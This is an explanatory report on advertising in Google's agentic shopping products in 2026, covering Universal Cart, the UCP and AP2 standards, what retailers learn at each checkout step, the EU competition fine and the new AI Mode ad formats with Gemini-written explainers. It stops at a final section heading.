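# Advertising in Google's agentic shopping: what Google Marketing Live 2026 offered advertisers and what followed

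## What Google told advertisers in May 2026

In agentic shopping, an AI system does part of the work of shopping for a person, from comparing products to paying for them. By 2026 Google, Amazon, Walmart and OpenAI had all built systems for it. Google has an unusual stake in it because its main business is advertising. Companies pay Google to show their products to people who are looking for something to buy. If software does the looking, fewer people may see those ads, or the ads may have to work differently.

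On 19 May 2026, at its developer conference I/O, Google announced Universal Cart, a shopping basket that holds items from many retailers and works across Google's services. On 20 May, it held Google Marketing Live, its annual event for showing new products to advertisers. PPC Land (2026), a news site about online advertising, counted this as the thirteenth. Google broadcast the two-hour keynote from Mountain View, California, to viewers in more than 100 countries. In its posts from those two days, Google said many of the features would arrive "soon" or "in the coming months", and several did not arrive until the autumn.

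### How Google sells a search ad

A search ad begins with a query. Someone types "running shoes wide feet", and Google at once holds an auction among the advertisers whose ads could match, with a separate auction for each ad location on the page. Each advertiser has set a bid, which is the most it will pay for one click. The highest bid does not always win. On its help pages Google lists six factors:

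- the bid
- the quality of the ad and of the page it leads to
- the expected effect of extras such as a phone number or further links
- minimum quality thresholds for each position
- the context, including the search terms, the person's location and device, and the time
- how close the competing ads are to one another

Google calls the resulting score Ad Rank. An advertiser with a very relevant ad can rank above a rival who bid more, and pay less for the higher position.

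The advertiser normally pays when the person clicks. The click opens the retailer's site, where the visitor looks at the shoes and perhaps other things, then buys or leaves. If she buys, code on the site reports the sale to Google, and Google credits it to one or more ads. The rule for giving that credit is called attribution. Suppose 100 clicks at 80 cents each cost a shop $80, and three of the visitors buy shoes at $120. Dividing the $360 of sales credited to the ads by the $80 gives a return on ad spend (ROAS) of 4.5. The shop uses such figures to decide whether to spend more.

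McKinsey's *Rewiring Advertising* describes a different way to buy the same shoes. A shopper asks her AI assistant for the best running shoe for wide feet under $150 that can arrive by Thursday. The assistant offers three options with a short reason for each. She taps one and checks out without opening a retailer's site.

The shopper still enters a query, though a longer one, and a seller might still pay for a place among the three options. But the shopper no longer visits the retailer's site, so they don't see the sponsored listings the retailer sells there. They tap a suggestion or a payment button instead, and code on the retailer's product page has no visit to record. In McKinsey's more extreme version, the agent also picks the shoe, so no person needs to look at an ad. McKinsey sells advice to companies facing this change, and its example is an illustration that doesn't show how many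 people shop this way.

### Three levels of delegation

How much of the ordinary chain disappears depends on how much the shopper hands over. It helps to separate advice, approval and autonomy.

With advice, the AI finds and compares products, and the person decides and pays. AI Mode, the conversational form of Google Search, works this way, answering in generated text and accepting follow-up questions. It can draw on the Shopping Graph, Google's catalogue of more than 60 billion product listings, which retailers help to fill by sending Google files of their prices, stock and descriptions. The new ad formats that Google showed for AI Mode also mostly give advice, as does Business Agent, a chat assistant that answers product questions in a retailer's own voice. Google launched Business Agent in January 2026, and Lowe's, Michael's, Poshmark and Reebok were among the first retailers to use it.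 A shopper who takes advice from these tools can still click through to a shop, so the old chain can survive almost whole.

When a purchase requires approval, the AI prepares it and the person approves it. Google had offered a version of this, called agentic checkout, since November 2025. The shopper sets a target price for an item. According to Google's help pages, if the price falls far enough, she gets a notification and authorises the purchase, the payment method and the delivery address. An AI agent then visits the retailer's site, checks that the price matches the amount she authorised, and pays. "We'll always ask for your permission first," Vidhya Srinivasan, Google's vice-president for ads and commerce, told Digital Commerce 360 (2025) at the launch.

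Paying inside a Google service, known as native checkout, also belongs here, though the AI does less. Google already has the shopper's card and address, but the shopper still presses the button to pay. Universal Cart offers native checkout for some retailers and sends shoppers to the retailer's own site for others. It reached US users of Search and the Gemini app on 15 October (Ganapathy, 2026, *An intelligent new shopping cart*).

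Autonomy means that the person sets limits beforehand and the AI buys when they are met, without asking again. Google described such a feature at I/O in *Introducing the Universal Cart and more ways to help you shop* (2026). Shoppers would be able to name the brands and products they wanted and set a spending limit, and the agent would buy only if those conditions were met. The feature was to come first to Gemini Spark, a personal agent in the Gemini app.

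The autumn release was more cautious. Google renamed Spark "Tasks" in October, according to Steele (2026) in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free*, and on 17 November it gave Tasks the ability to make purchases. In an example from Josh Woodward, the vice-president who runs the Gemini app, Gemini compared USB-C chargers, asked about wattage and colour, found a $10 discount code and checked out through Google Pay. Users can set a hard spending cap, but they still have to approve purchases, because Gemini pauses for confirmation before it clicks "Buy", according to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026). Google has admitted that the agent sometimes leaves the final click to the user, as Rijo (2026) noted in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*.

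| Google product | Highest level reached | Announced | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Mode | Advice; approval where it offers checkout | 2025 | In wide use |
| Business Agent | Advice | January 2026 | Live with US retailers since January |
| Agentic checkout at a target price | Approval | November 2025 | US only, selected retailers |
| Universal Cart | Approval | 19 May 2026 | US Search and Gemini app since 15 October |
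| Gemini Tasks, formerly Spark | Approval | May 2026 | Purchases since 17 November, starting in the US |
| Payments with no person present | Autonomy | In the payment standard AP2 | Standard published; Tasks still asks before buying |

In most of what Google showed advertisers on 20 May, the shopping agent either advised the shopper or needed her approval to buy. Advertisers still had a person to persuade, even when she no longer visited the shop.

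### The standards behind the products

An agent that buys things has to exchange information with retailers and payment firms. Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is an open standard for this exchange, covering product, basket and order data. *New tech and tools for retailers to succeed* (Srinivasan, 2026) announced it on 11 January and described it as a common language that spares companies a separate connection for every agent. For example, linking ten agents to a thousand retailers individually could require 10,000 connections, compared with 1,010 if each party builds one connection to a shared standard.

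*Shopping Protocols for AI Agents* explains that under UCP a business declares which functions it supports, and agents can then present options, submit orders, arrange payment and manage delivery. The retailer remains the merchant of record, the business legally responsible for the sale. UCP checkout began in Google's AI services and moved into the main search results on 5 May, two weeks before I/O, when a "Buy" button appeared in ordinary listings for the furniture retailer Wayfair. At Marketing Live, Google said the same checkout would soon work inside some ads. In *How we're helping retailers thrive with new Universal Commerce Protocol features* (2026), it also promised expansion to Canada and Australia, later to the UK, and to hotel bookings and food delivery.

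Google developed UCP with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart, and more than 20 other companies endorsed it at the launch, including Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Best Buy and Zalando. By May, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe had joined to help steer it. "It may just be the first time we all agree on something," Srinivasan said on stage, as PPC Land reported.

Companies that support UCP can also back rival standards, and retailers that support it don't have to admit every agent that uses it. Stripe also backs the rival Agentic Commerce Protocol, together with OpenAI and PayPal. Amazon helps steer UCP but, as Steele noted, blocked Meta's Muse assistant from shopping on its site later in the year.

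Payment is a separate problem because card systems are designed for a person clicking "buy" on a trusted website. When an agent buys instead, the retailer cannot tell whether the customer approved that particular purchase or the agent misunderstood her, and it is unclear who is accountable if something goes wrong, according to the documentation for Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). AP2 is Google's response, a standard for recording what a person has authorised an agent to buy and spend. Google introduced it in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 firms, including Mastercard, PayPal and Coinbase, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

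AP2 works through mandates, which are digital records with a cryptographic signature that reveals any tampering. Take a shopper who wants a particular shoe for at most $150 and is happy for the agent to buy it while she is asleep:

1. An open checkout mandate records what she wants, before any basket exists.
2. An open payment mandate records her budget and the cards the agent may use.
3. The agent finds the shoe at $139. A closed checkout mandate now fixes the item and the terms, and the retailer receives it.
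4. A closed payment mandate ties the sum of $139 to that one basket. It goes to the firms that handle the payment.

A shopper who is present can approve the finished basket, so the agent does not need a standing permission. Support for purchases made while the shopper is absent came with AP2's 0.2 release, which Google published when it gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. Google's example, in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, was an agent that buys limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale. The technology for autonomous purchases therefore exists, but Google has so far chosen to keep a confirmation step in its own shopping agent.

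When a customer disputes a purchase, AP2's records can show what information each party had, but someone still has to bear the loss. The records do not help a customer whose agent bought something she never approved, according to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026).

### The pitch and the "mirage"

Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, opened Marketing Live by saying that AI had moved "from chat to act". He conceded that agents "weren't actually all that useful yet" a year earlier. But his case to advertisers rested mainly on search. According to the transcript, *Google Marketing Live 2026* (2026), AI Mode had passed one billion monthly users within about a year, and searches in it had doubled every quarter and were on average three times as long as traditional ones.

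Advertisers have traditionally chosen keywords, the words and phrases that make their ads eligible for an auction, but nobody can list in advance every long, specific question people now ask AI Mode. Schindler told advertisers to let Google's AI do the matching, and Srinivasan said, "You can't choose keywords anymore." She also said, "Now, you can ask Google anything, so the best ads must be answers." In practice, Google's Gemini model writes some of an ad's text to suit the question. Google called this "reinventing what an ad is" in its guide to the event (Google, 2026).

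Shops cannot use two of Schindler's figures to predict what an agent will bring them. He said that every dollar spent on Google Search brings an advertiser six dollars it would not otherwise have had. According to the footnote, that is an average from 143 controlled tests between January 2021 and July 2024, before AI Mode existed, so it describes the older kind of search, with its clicks and visits. He also said that AI Max, one of Google's automated campaign tools, brings 27% more conversions (sales or other actions an advertiser wants) than manual campaigns, but the footnote restricts that result to advertisers outside retail.

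Dan Taylor, Google's vice-president of global ads, told the press that week that 2026 was the year of "fully transitioning from AI's potential into its everyday reality", according to AdExchanger's *Google Wants To Do Your Shopping For You At GML This Year* (2026). When someone asked whether people want to shop in chats, given that OpenAI had withdrawn its checkout from ChatGPT, Ashish Gupta, who runs merchant shopping at Google, replied that "more and more people are coming to AI surfaces to shop" and that their queries were getting much richer.

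That may well be true, but a rich query shows only that someone wants advice. OpenAI's retreat had raised doubts about whether people also want to pay inside the chat, and Gupta gave no figure for that.

AdExchanger, an advertising trade publication, had raised this doubt about a week earlier in *Is Agentic Commerce An Oasis Or Mirage?*. Its columnist found some grounds for optimism. Shoppers who use Walmart's assistant, Sparky, spend 35% more per order on average, and Shopify reported that orders from AI searches had risen nearly thirteenfold. But both companies have a stake in the outcome, and their figures are weaker evidence than they seem. People with a large order to fill may be more likely to use Sparky in the first place, and Shopify's increase may have started from a very small number of orders.

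Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that outside shopping agents often get prices and product details wrong. Amazon competes with those agents, but the columnist had tested many of them and agreed, having found that the products they recommended were often unavailable.

The disagreement is partly about what "agentic shopping" means. AdExchanger uses the term for giving an agent one's payment details and the freedom to buy, which covers autonomy and the stronger forms of approval. Google uses it more loosely, for AI that completes tasks on people's behalf. Someone who asks Sparky about vitamins and then buys a bottle has not given an agent her credit card, and might not consider this agentic shopping. On the evidence available in May, people were already using AI advice when they shopped, but the case for AI purchasing rested largely on expectation. Criteo, an advertising technology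 company that had connected its services to ChatGPT, distinguished between the two when it told investors that its forecasts assumed no material revenue from agentic AI.

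## Universal Cart: the shopping basket moves to Google

An online shop usually keeps the shopping basket on its own website, so it knows when someone puts a pair of boots in the basket and leaves, and it can try to win her back. Universal Cart moves the basket to Google, where it can hold products from competing shops. The shops still make the sale, but until the shopper decides to buy, they may not know what she has saved, while Google does. Much online advertising depends on that knowledge.

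### One purchase, step by step

*Google's Universal Cart reaches US Search and Gemini, but not YouTube* (Rijo, 2026) recounts the example that Ganapathy, who manages Google's consumer shopping products, used to introduce the cart. A shopper saves a Steve Madden handbag she finds in AI Mode. Later, in the Gemini app, she adds a sweater from Quince and a lip gloss from Ulta Beauty. All three items are in the cart when she returns to it.

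Google then uses the listings in its Shopping Graph to track the saved products, and notifies the shopper when one drops in price or comes back into stock. The cart can also suggest a payment card from Google Wallet whose perks suit the purchase. If Google finds a promotional code that applies, the cart shows it.

Codes can also appear before the shopper has saved anything. *Google Search product panels gain Add to cart and Buy now buttons* (Rijo, 2026) describes a search for "duo case" that returned a phone case from the seller Casely. Google's panel applied the code FALL15, which took $10.50 off the $70 base price, and showed that the code would expire in ten days. The total was $59.50 plus tax, with free delivery. Below the price were a large blue "Visit site" button and two smaller ones, "Add to cart" and "Buy now", and the shopper could get the discount without opening Casely's site.

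When the shopper is ready to pay, she either uses Google Pay inside the cart or transfers the items to the retailer's own basket. Either way, the retailer sends the confirmation, ships the goods and handles any complaint. Google named Nike, Sephora, Target, Ulta Beauty, Walmart and Wayfair as places to try the simpler checkout, along with many shops that run on Shopify.

### What arrived in October

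In May, Google said the cart would reach Search and the Gemini app in the US "this summer", with YouTube and Gmail to follow. Some articles from that week suggest that it was already available. PPC Land (2026), for example, wrote that Google had "launched the Universal Cart", although the same article said shoppers would get it in the summer. The US launch came on 15 October, when Google published a post whose page title says the cart "launches today in the U.S."

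That was after the summer had ended, and the product was smaller than the one Google had described. Ganapathy did not mention YouTube or Gmail. Google never gave a date for those two, so they are not technically late, but it has not confirmed that they are still coming.

A more significant omission from the launch description is the compatibility check, the feature that depended most on AI reasoning. In May, Google had imagined a shopper building her first PC from parts sold by several retailers. The cart would detect that two of the parts were incompatible and suggest alternatives. The remaining features are useful, but price alerts, coupon codes and saved baskets all existed before AI agents did. The main novelty is having them in one place, across many shops and next to the search results.

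The search consultant Glenn Gabe found Universal Cart on his account on 17 October, and by the end of the month many US users were seeing "Add to cart" and "Buy now" buttons in ordinary search results. Google has not published the share of users who have the cart.

Retailers have joined more slowly. In mid-September, Southern (2026) reported in *Google UCP Update Lets Merchants Enable Cart Transfer To Site* that Google was starting to let them switch on cart transfer through a settings area in Merchant Center, the tool they already use to send Google their product data. According to Rijo (2026), in *Canada and Australia face 2027 wait for Google's Merchant Center UCP hub*, a retailer builds the technical connection, fills in an interest form and waits for Google to select it. The retailer can then choose cart transfer, native checkout or both, and can let customers link their store accounts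 to keep their loyalty benefits.

The same settings area is due in Canada and Australia early in 2027. In May, Google had promised checkout in those countries "in the coming months".

### What the retailer learns, and when

The two checkout routes give the retailer different information at different moments. Google's instructions for developers set this out quite precisely.

Google stores the shopper's list itself and does not notify the retailer when she adds a product, according to *购物车 API 实现*, the Chinese edition of Google's technical reference for the cart. Google contacts the retailer once, when she clicks to transfer her basket. It sends the product numbers and quantities, and the retailer's system replies with a link to a page on its own site with those products already in the basket.

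This transfer is a one-way handoff (Southern, 2026, *Google's Universal Cart Is Live*). Google's *Cart API*, a guide for retailers, presents it as an opportunity, because a shopper who arrives with a full basket may add something else. The retailer also regains much of what it would get from an ordinary visit. It can see which pages the shopper views, and if she leaves without paying, it has the usual abandoned basket.

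In native checkout, when the shopper presses "Buy now" or chooses to check out on Google from her cart, Google sends the retailer the products and her city, state and ZIP code. The retailer needs the location to work out tax and delivery. In an example from Google's *Native checkout REST API implementation*, changing the delivery city from Sunnyvale to Mountain View raises the total for an order of running shoes and a T-shirt from $145.99 to $147.69.

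Google sends the retailer the shopper's name, email address, phone number and full delivery address only when she presses "Pay with GPay". It then sends the payment details, with some information to help the retailer detect fraud. The retailer takes the payment and creates the order.

| What the shopper does | What the retailer receives | Can it remind her if she stops there? |
|---|---|---|
| Saves a product in Universal Cart | Nothing | No |
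| Transfers the basket to the retailer's site | Products and quantities, then a visit | Yes, with ads after the visit, or by email if it knows her address |
| Presses "Buy now" or "Checkout on Google" | Products, city, state and ZIP code | Not from these details |
| Presses "Pay with GPay" | Name, contact details, full address and payment details | It has her contact details, but she has normally bought |

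A retailer that uses native checkout can know, for example, that someone in Sunnyvale nearly bought a pair of running shoes, but have no way to write to her. Account linking may change this for customers who have signed in.

The underlying standard, UCP, would let Google pass on more, because its carts have optional fields for details about the buyer and for the ad campaign or click that brought them there. Google's sample request for a cart transfer, however, contains only the products and quantities. A retailer that wants to know which ad led to a saved basket depends on Google to fill in the optional fields.

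Google, meanwhile, sees the whole basket. If the shopper has saved two similar handbags from different shops, Google can see which brands are competing for her money and when she removes one of the bags, but neither shop can.

### Who reminds the shopper

Shoppers abandon close to 70 percent of online baskets, according to figures PPC Land cited when Google announced the cart. Retailers commonly try to win some of these shoppers back by emailing them about the items they left behind. Without an email address, a retailer can pay for retargeting, which shows people ads on other sites for products they have already looked at.

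Both methods depend on the retailer observing something the shopper does. When a shopper saves a product from a Google results page without opening the retailer's site, the retailer doesn't see it, so it cannot email her or add her to a retargeting list. Google can still send her an alert. MediaPost's *Google Unveils 'Universal' Cart, Turns Web Into Marketplace* (2026) predicted that abandoned Universal Carts would change retargeting in several major ways, including where the data is held.

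The prediction is reasonable, but an item saved in Universal Cart is not quite the same as an abandoned basket. Google tells developers that the cart is for shoppers who have not yet shown a clear intention to check out, and it encourages people to save things and wait for a better price. Many of them might never have put the product in the retailer's own basket, in which case the retailer has not lost an abandoned basket.

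Shoppers can also still press "Visit site", which remains the most prominent button. If they do so before saving the product, the retailer can follow up with them as usual. Schindler told investors in April that agentic shopping was "additive", meaning that it added to existing shopping habits rather than displacing them. If he is right, retargeting will lose little. To judge that, retailers would need to know how many people save a product without visiting the shop, and Google has not published that figure.

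The clearer change is in the kind of reminder that works. A retargeting ad can repeat the same offer at the same price, but Google's alert goes out when the price falls or the product is back in stock. A retailer that wants to bring a shopper back to her saved basket therefore has a reason to cut the price or offer a discount code, which reduces its margin.

The imaginary shoe shop from the previous section spent $80 on ads to sell three pairs of $120 shoes, or about $27 a sale. A 15 percent discount costs less per pair, at $18, but every buyer gets it, including those who would have paid $120. If ten people buy and only three of them needed the discount, the shop has given up $180 to gain three sales, or $60 for each. Some people who click on ads would have bought anyway too, but a shop can aim a retargeting ad at particular visitors, while a public price cut reaches everybody.

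The shop also has to choose its discount without knowing how many people are waiting for one. Google's *How to start UCP integration in Merchant Center* describes an analytics page for retailers that covers the checkout process, but according to Rijo's November report, retailers can't see saved baskets until shoppers transfer them. Google can count the people who have saved the shoes, but the shop can't tell whether there are five or five thousand.

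Google sells retargeting ads too, so free alerts could replace some of its own ads as well as its competitors'. Google could also charge retailers for the alerts, but it has not announced a plan to do so.

### What Google has not disclosed

Neither the May announcement nor the four functions Ganapathy described in October include advertising in the cart, but that does not rule it out. A cart is a valuable place to advertise because shoppers looking at it are close to spending money, and supermarkets have long charged brands for positions near the till.

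Suppose, in the PC example, that the cart warns a shopper that her graphics card will not fit and suggests three others. She would probably take this as technical advice, so she would want to know if a manufacturer had paid to be included. Manufacturers that were left out would want to know too. Google has not explained how the cart would choose such alternatives. It has also not explained how the cart orders products and offers, so a retailer cannot tell whether accepting native checkout would improve its ranking.

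What retailers pay is also unclear. Rijo found nothing in the launch post about fees or the terms retailers accept. Terms do exist at least for native checkout, where Google requires retailers to agree to the UCP Program Addendum. The checklist for shops that only accept transferred baskets does not include that step, and those shops have less to set up, so transfer is the easier choice for a wary retailer.

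A Google fee would matter more than usual because retailers could not pass it on only to shoppers who use Google's basket. In January, critics worried that AI shopping would let retailers charge different people different prices. Google replied that retailers could not show higher prices on its services than on their own sites. This rule protects shoppers, but it means a retailer would have to absorb the fee or raise its prices everywhere.

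### The competition question

Google now sells the ads, compares the products and keeps the basket. These are ordinary businesses, and other companies also combine them, including Amazon, which sells many of the goods as well. The concern about Google is that most people begin a search there, so it can steer them towards its own services before they have seen anybody else's. Competition lawyers call this self-preferencing.

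The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) forbids the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, from favouring their own services. On 23 July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €460 million for giving its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports services better treatment in Search, according to the Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). The rest of the €890 million was for restrictions in Google's app store. The Commission objected to Google putting its own services at the top of the page, or giving them richer pictures and filters, without giving similar services from other companies the same prominence. Google had 60 days to comply.

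The fine was small, at 0.13 percent of the turnover of Google's parent company, Alphabet (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*). Penalties for failing to comply could reach 5 percent.

Google changed its European search results on 8 September, about two weeks before the deadline. *Google Search is being forced to change* (Mehta, 2026) reports that the changes let rival specialist search services appear ahead of Google's own. Google also dropped its free product listings in Europe and called the result the biggest reduction in search quality in its history. *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that every figure behind that claim came from Google.

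The change has not pushed Google out of European shopping searches. In November, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Shopping Dominating The European Product Search Results Post DMA* that Google Shopping appeared 16 to 35 times more often than the next service, based on data from BrightEdge, a search marketing company. This does not prove favouritism, because Google may have more products to show, but it suggests that rival comparison sites have gained little so far.

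The Commission's decision does not cover Universal Cart, but Constantin (2026) connected the two in *Google launches Universal Cart in the US*, noting that Google's plans for its checkout name Canada, Australia and the UK but not the EU, and calling this "not an oversight". Google named those three countries in May, two months before the fine, but it already knew that the Commission had reached a preliminary view against it in March 2025. Google has not given a reason for leaving out the EU.

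Constantin also described the cart as "exactly that kind of placement" for which the Commission had fined Google, which overstates the decision's scope. The decision, *Case DMA.100193* (European Commission, 2026), concerns how Google ranks its own services, including its comparison-shopping service, against those of other companies. A basket that holds products from Nike and Walmart does not by itself break the ranking rule, since Google does not sell shoes in competition with them.

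The stronger case concerns the buttons. If Google's own product listings carry an "Add to cart" button and listings from a rival comparison site cannot, Google's listings offer a more direct route to a sale. That would resemble the richer displays the Commission objected to. Its legality could depend on whether Google offered rivals an equivalent, and on how the Commission decides to treat AI. The Commission's July finding did not cover AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of search results. Google has proposed ways to apply the decision to those summaries and to AI Mode, and is still discussing them with the Commission.

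A week before the fine, the European Commission also ordered Google to give competing AI services the same access to Android phones as Gemini has, according to its *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). This could help a rival shopping assistant reach people on their phones, but it would not give that assistant a place in Google's search results.

Google's main reply to worries about its role is that the retailer, as merchant of record, keeps the sale and the customer. This is a good answer to the fear that Google will become a marketplace like Amazon, with its own name on the receipt. It is less convincing about the customer relationship, which for most retailers begins when someone first looks at a product, well before payment. It also doesn't address ranking, since a retailer can be the legal seller in every transaction and still lose sales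 if Google shows its products lower down.

The UK may have to consider these questions sooner than the EU, since it is on Google's list. In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the regulator to set rules for Google's conduct, including how it ranks results. The designation covered AI Mode but not the Gemini app. Universal Cart works in both, so a British shopper could save a handbag in AI Mode and pay for it in the Gemini app, outside the designation.

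## Ads written into AI Mode's answers

In AI Mode, shoppers find products by reading an answer that Gemini writes, and there may be no list of links for an ad to sit above. At Marketing Live, Google showed ads that appear inside these answers, with some of the ad text written by Gemini.

### Three formats and what has launched

Google calls the first format Conversational Discovery ads. Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) gives the example of someone who wants low-maintenance ways to make their house smell like a spa or "a rainy forest". Few sellers of home fragrance would have chosen that phrase as a keyword. Gemini builds an ad around the question, picking out the product features that fit it. An ad for a scented-oil diffuser might mention its pine scent and refills that last two months. The ad also contains an AI explainer, which is Gemini's description of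 the product, shown next to the advertiser's own material.

Highlighted Answers are ads that appear when AI Mode answers a question with a list. If someone asks for the best language apps for a trip, one of the apps listed can be an ad, again with an AI explainer. Google says only highly relevant, high-quality ads are eligible. The ad is labeled "Sponsored", but Search Engine Roundtable, a search news site, said it "kind of looks like part of the answer".

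AI-powered Shopping ads are meant for the ordinary search page and for big purchases such as fridges and TVs. A normal shopping ad takes its picture, title and price from the product feed, a file the retailer sends to Google. When someone searches for an espresso machine, the AI-powered version also includes an explanation, written on the spot, of why a particular machine may suit them (PPC Land, 2026).

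| Format | Where it appears | Who writes the text | Label | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational Discovery ads | In an AI Mode answer | Gemini writes the explainer and tailors the ad; the advertiser supplies material | "Sponsored" | In US tests since May; no general launch announced |
| Highlighted Answers | In a list of AI Mode recommendations | Gemini writes the explainer; the advertiser supplies material | "Sponsored" | In US tests since May; no general launch announced |
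| AI-powered Shopping ads | On the ordinary search page | Gemini writes the explainer; product details come from the retailer | Google's announcement does not specify one; existing shopping ads say "Sponsored" | Promised for the US in 2026; no launch announced |

Most ads people see in AI Mode are simpler. Adam (2026) explains in *How To Advertise In Google AI Mode For Ecommerce* that Google builds them from the product feed. They typically show a picture, a price and a rating. In late August, Schwartz (2026) described rows of them in the middle of answers and a similar block at the bottom, in *Google AI Mode Inline Shopping Carousel Ads & Single Ad Unit*. By early November, a single response could contain four ads, as he reported in *Google AI Mode With Four Ads* (2026).

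On 28 October, Google extended AI Mode ads to ten more countries, including India, Canada and Australia, and promised them for Brazil, Mexico and the UK by the end of the year, according to *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries* (Schwartz, 2026). In the US, it also began to show ads after follow-up questions. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks about laptops, then narrows the search to models under $1,000, and can now see ads both times.

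Google's Dan Taylor had earlier said that ads shown too early in a conversation feel "intrusive" and create "a trust problem", according to PPC Land (2026). But in *Google AI Mode Multiturn Ads*, Schwartz (2026) describes trying the new version and getting ads with the first answer, then more with the third and fourth follow-ups.

Some of these simpler ads are already worded like the assistant's replies. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows*, describes a conversation about FootJoy golf shoes in which AI Mode ended its answer by asking about sizes and spikes. Directly below was a "Sponsored" block with four pairs of shoes. Its heading read like a continuation of the conversation, offering "some options available from local retailers". Only two of the four pairs came with a location, so the heading could have misled a shopper about which ones were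 sold nearby. Google has not explained how it generates such headings.

### How an advertiser gets in

Google chooses which ads appear as Highlighted Answers, and it recommends two automated campaign tools to advertisers who want to be eligible. AI Max works within search campaigns and matches ads to searches beyond the advertiser's keywords. Performance Max needs no keywords and places ads across Google's services.

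Google explains in a help page, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Help Doc On Ads In AI Overviews & Experiences*, that it matches ads to the AI's answer as well as to the question. For example, a question about a dirty pool might not mention equipment, but if the answer recommends vacuuming, Google may show ads for pool vacuums.

Advertisers don't strictly need AI Max to appear in AI Mode, though Search Engine Land, another trade site, complained that Google's sales staff pitch it as necessary for appearing in AI answers to searches for a company's own brand. Ginny Marvin, Google's liaison to advertisers, said in May that campaigns using broad match remain eligible for AI Mode without AI Max, according to TechWyse's *Google Ads Liaison Ginny Marvin Clarifies AI Max* (2026). Broad match lets Google show an ad for searches related to a keyword. Exact match, which keeps closely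 to the keyword's meaning, does not qualify for AI Overviews.

Advertisers can still choose keywords, but they can't use them to decide which AI answers their ads appear in, so Srinivasan's statement that "You can't choose keywords anymore" was too strong. AI Brief takes written instructions from advertisers. Google's announcement mentioned it as a way to reach the right audiences, but TechWyse still described it as "upcoming" a week after the event.

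AI Max can also rewrite an ad's headlines and descriptions and choose which page of the advertiser's site a click leads to. Unless the advertiser excludes such pages, a click may lead to a help file, an old blog post or a discarded test page, according to Search Engine Land's checklist for AI Max. Companies with a separate page for each area have had particular trouble, because the tool has "routinely mismatched" those pages. A roofing firm could pay for a click from someone in Denver that leads to its Boston page.

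Advertisers can exclude pages, switch off the wider matching for a group of ads and, according to Google's help pages, ban particular words or set rules for the tone of AI-written text. Google promotes these controls as one advantage of AI Max over Performance Max, which Google's *Get started with AI Max for Search campaigns* calls an "opaque box".

But advertisers have no setting that excludes a campaign only from AI Mode. *Google AI Mode ads*, a guide by the search advertising analytics company Adthena, says that US advertisers with eligible campaigns are already in AI Mode and cannot opt out. Some advertisers did not choose AI Max either. In April, Google announced that it would retire Dynamic Search Ads, an older automated format, and move its users to AI Max from September.

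Google's main evidence that advertisers should give up this control is the 27% increase in conversions outside retail that Schindler quoted on stage. PPC Land reports that the increase came at a similar cost per conversion or return on ad spend, which makes it more impressive. But the comparison is with campaigns that mostly use narrow keyword matching, so an advertiser who already uses broad match has less to gain.

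Evidence from the spring also weakened Schindler's argument about long questions. Adthena analysed 29.1 million queries and found that more than 60% of ad appearances in AI Overviews came on searches of three or four words, as PPC Land noted. Advertisers could have chosen many of those searches as keywords. Google's argument is stronger for the new formats, which are for longer questions, but Google has not published results for them.

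### Is the AI explainer independent?

Google calls the explainer in its two AI Mode formats "independent" and says this "ensures transparency and builds trust". PPC Land understood the word to mean independent of the advertiser, who has no direct say in the text. That reading is probably right, and it gives advertisers reason to worry, since Gemini may describe a product in a way its maker dislikes.

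A shopper reading an independent review of a diffuser usually assumes that the reviewer doesn't profit if she buys it. Google does have a stake. If it charges for these ads by the click, as it does for most search ads, it earns more from an explainer that makes the diffuser sound appealing than from one that mentions a weak scent.

Gemini also writes the answer around the ad, and in Conversational Discovery ads it tailors the advertiser's pitch. A shopper might read that a diffuser is an easy way to scent a room, see an ad for one, and then read an explainer on how little attention that diffuser needs. These would look like several sources in agreement, even though Gemini had produced all of them.

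Newspapers have a similar conflict when they review the products of companies that advertise with them, and the better ones keep reviewers away from ad sales staff. Google could similarly generate the explainer without telling the model which products are ads, and avoid using clicks to train the model or select explainers. The explainer would also need to draw on sources other than the seller and include a product's faults. Outsiders could then test this by comparing what Gemini writes about the same product when it is an ad and when it is not.

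Google has not said whether it does any of this. Its description of AI-powered Shopping ads gives some reason for doubt, because it says the explainer in those ads is for "highlighting why your product may be the right choice". That is a sales pitch, and Google does not call it "independent". Gemini writes both kinds of explainer, and Google has not said how Gemini's instructions for the two differ.

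The sources are a problem too. In the golf-shoe conversation, the answer's source cards, shown below the ads, all had Google's name and logo and led to entries in Google's own catalogue, the Shopping Graph. One began "Our softest foam combined with premium leather", which is plainly the seller's wording. Google can therefore present a seller's description as a source under its own name. The cards belonged to the unpaid answer, so they don't show what goes into an explainer, but an explainer that relied on the same catalogue would be repeating the advertiser in different words.

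Google says more broadly that advertising does not influence the substance of its AI answers. Juozas Kaziukenas, an industry analyst, questioned how much this means after he asked AI Mode about coffee makers and found a paid listing among the recommendations. He wrote that once ads appear in the middle of a conversation, "they are influencing how users read the answer" (PPC Land, 2026). Google's assurance is even harder to accept for Highlighted Answers, because the ad is an item on the list. Even if payment doesn't change how Gemini evaluates the other language apps, it changes which apps the reader sees. Google has not said whether the paid app takes the place of an unpaid one.

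Google does have a strong reason to keep people's trust. If its explainers recommended bad products, shoppers would notice and might stop using AI Mode, and Google would lose far more than a few clicks. This gives shoppers some protection against explainers that are wrong, but less against those that are accurate and selective, because a shopper who is fairly happy with her diffuser will probably never learn that Gemini left out a better one.

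### The survey behind "faster, more confident decisions"

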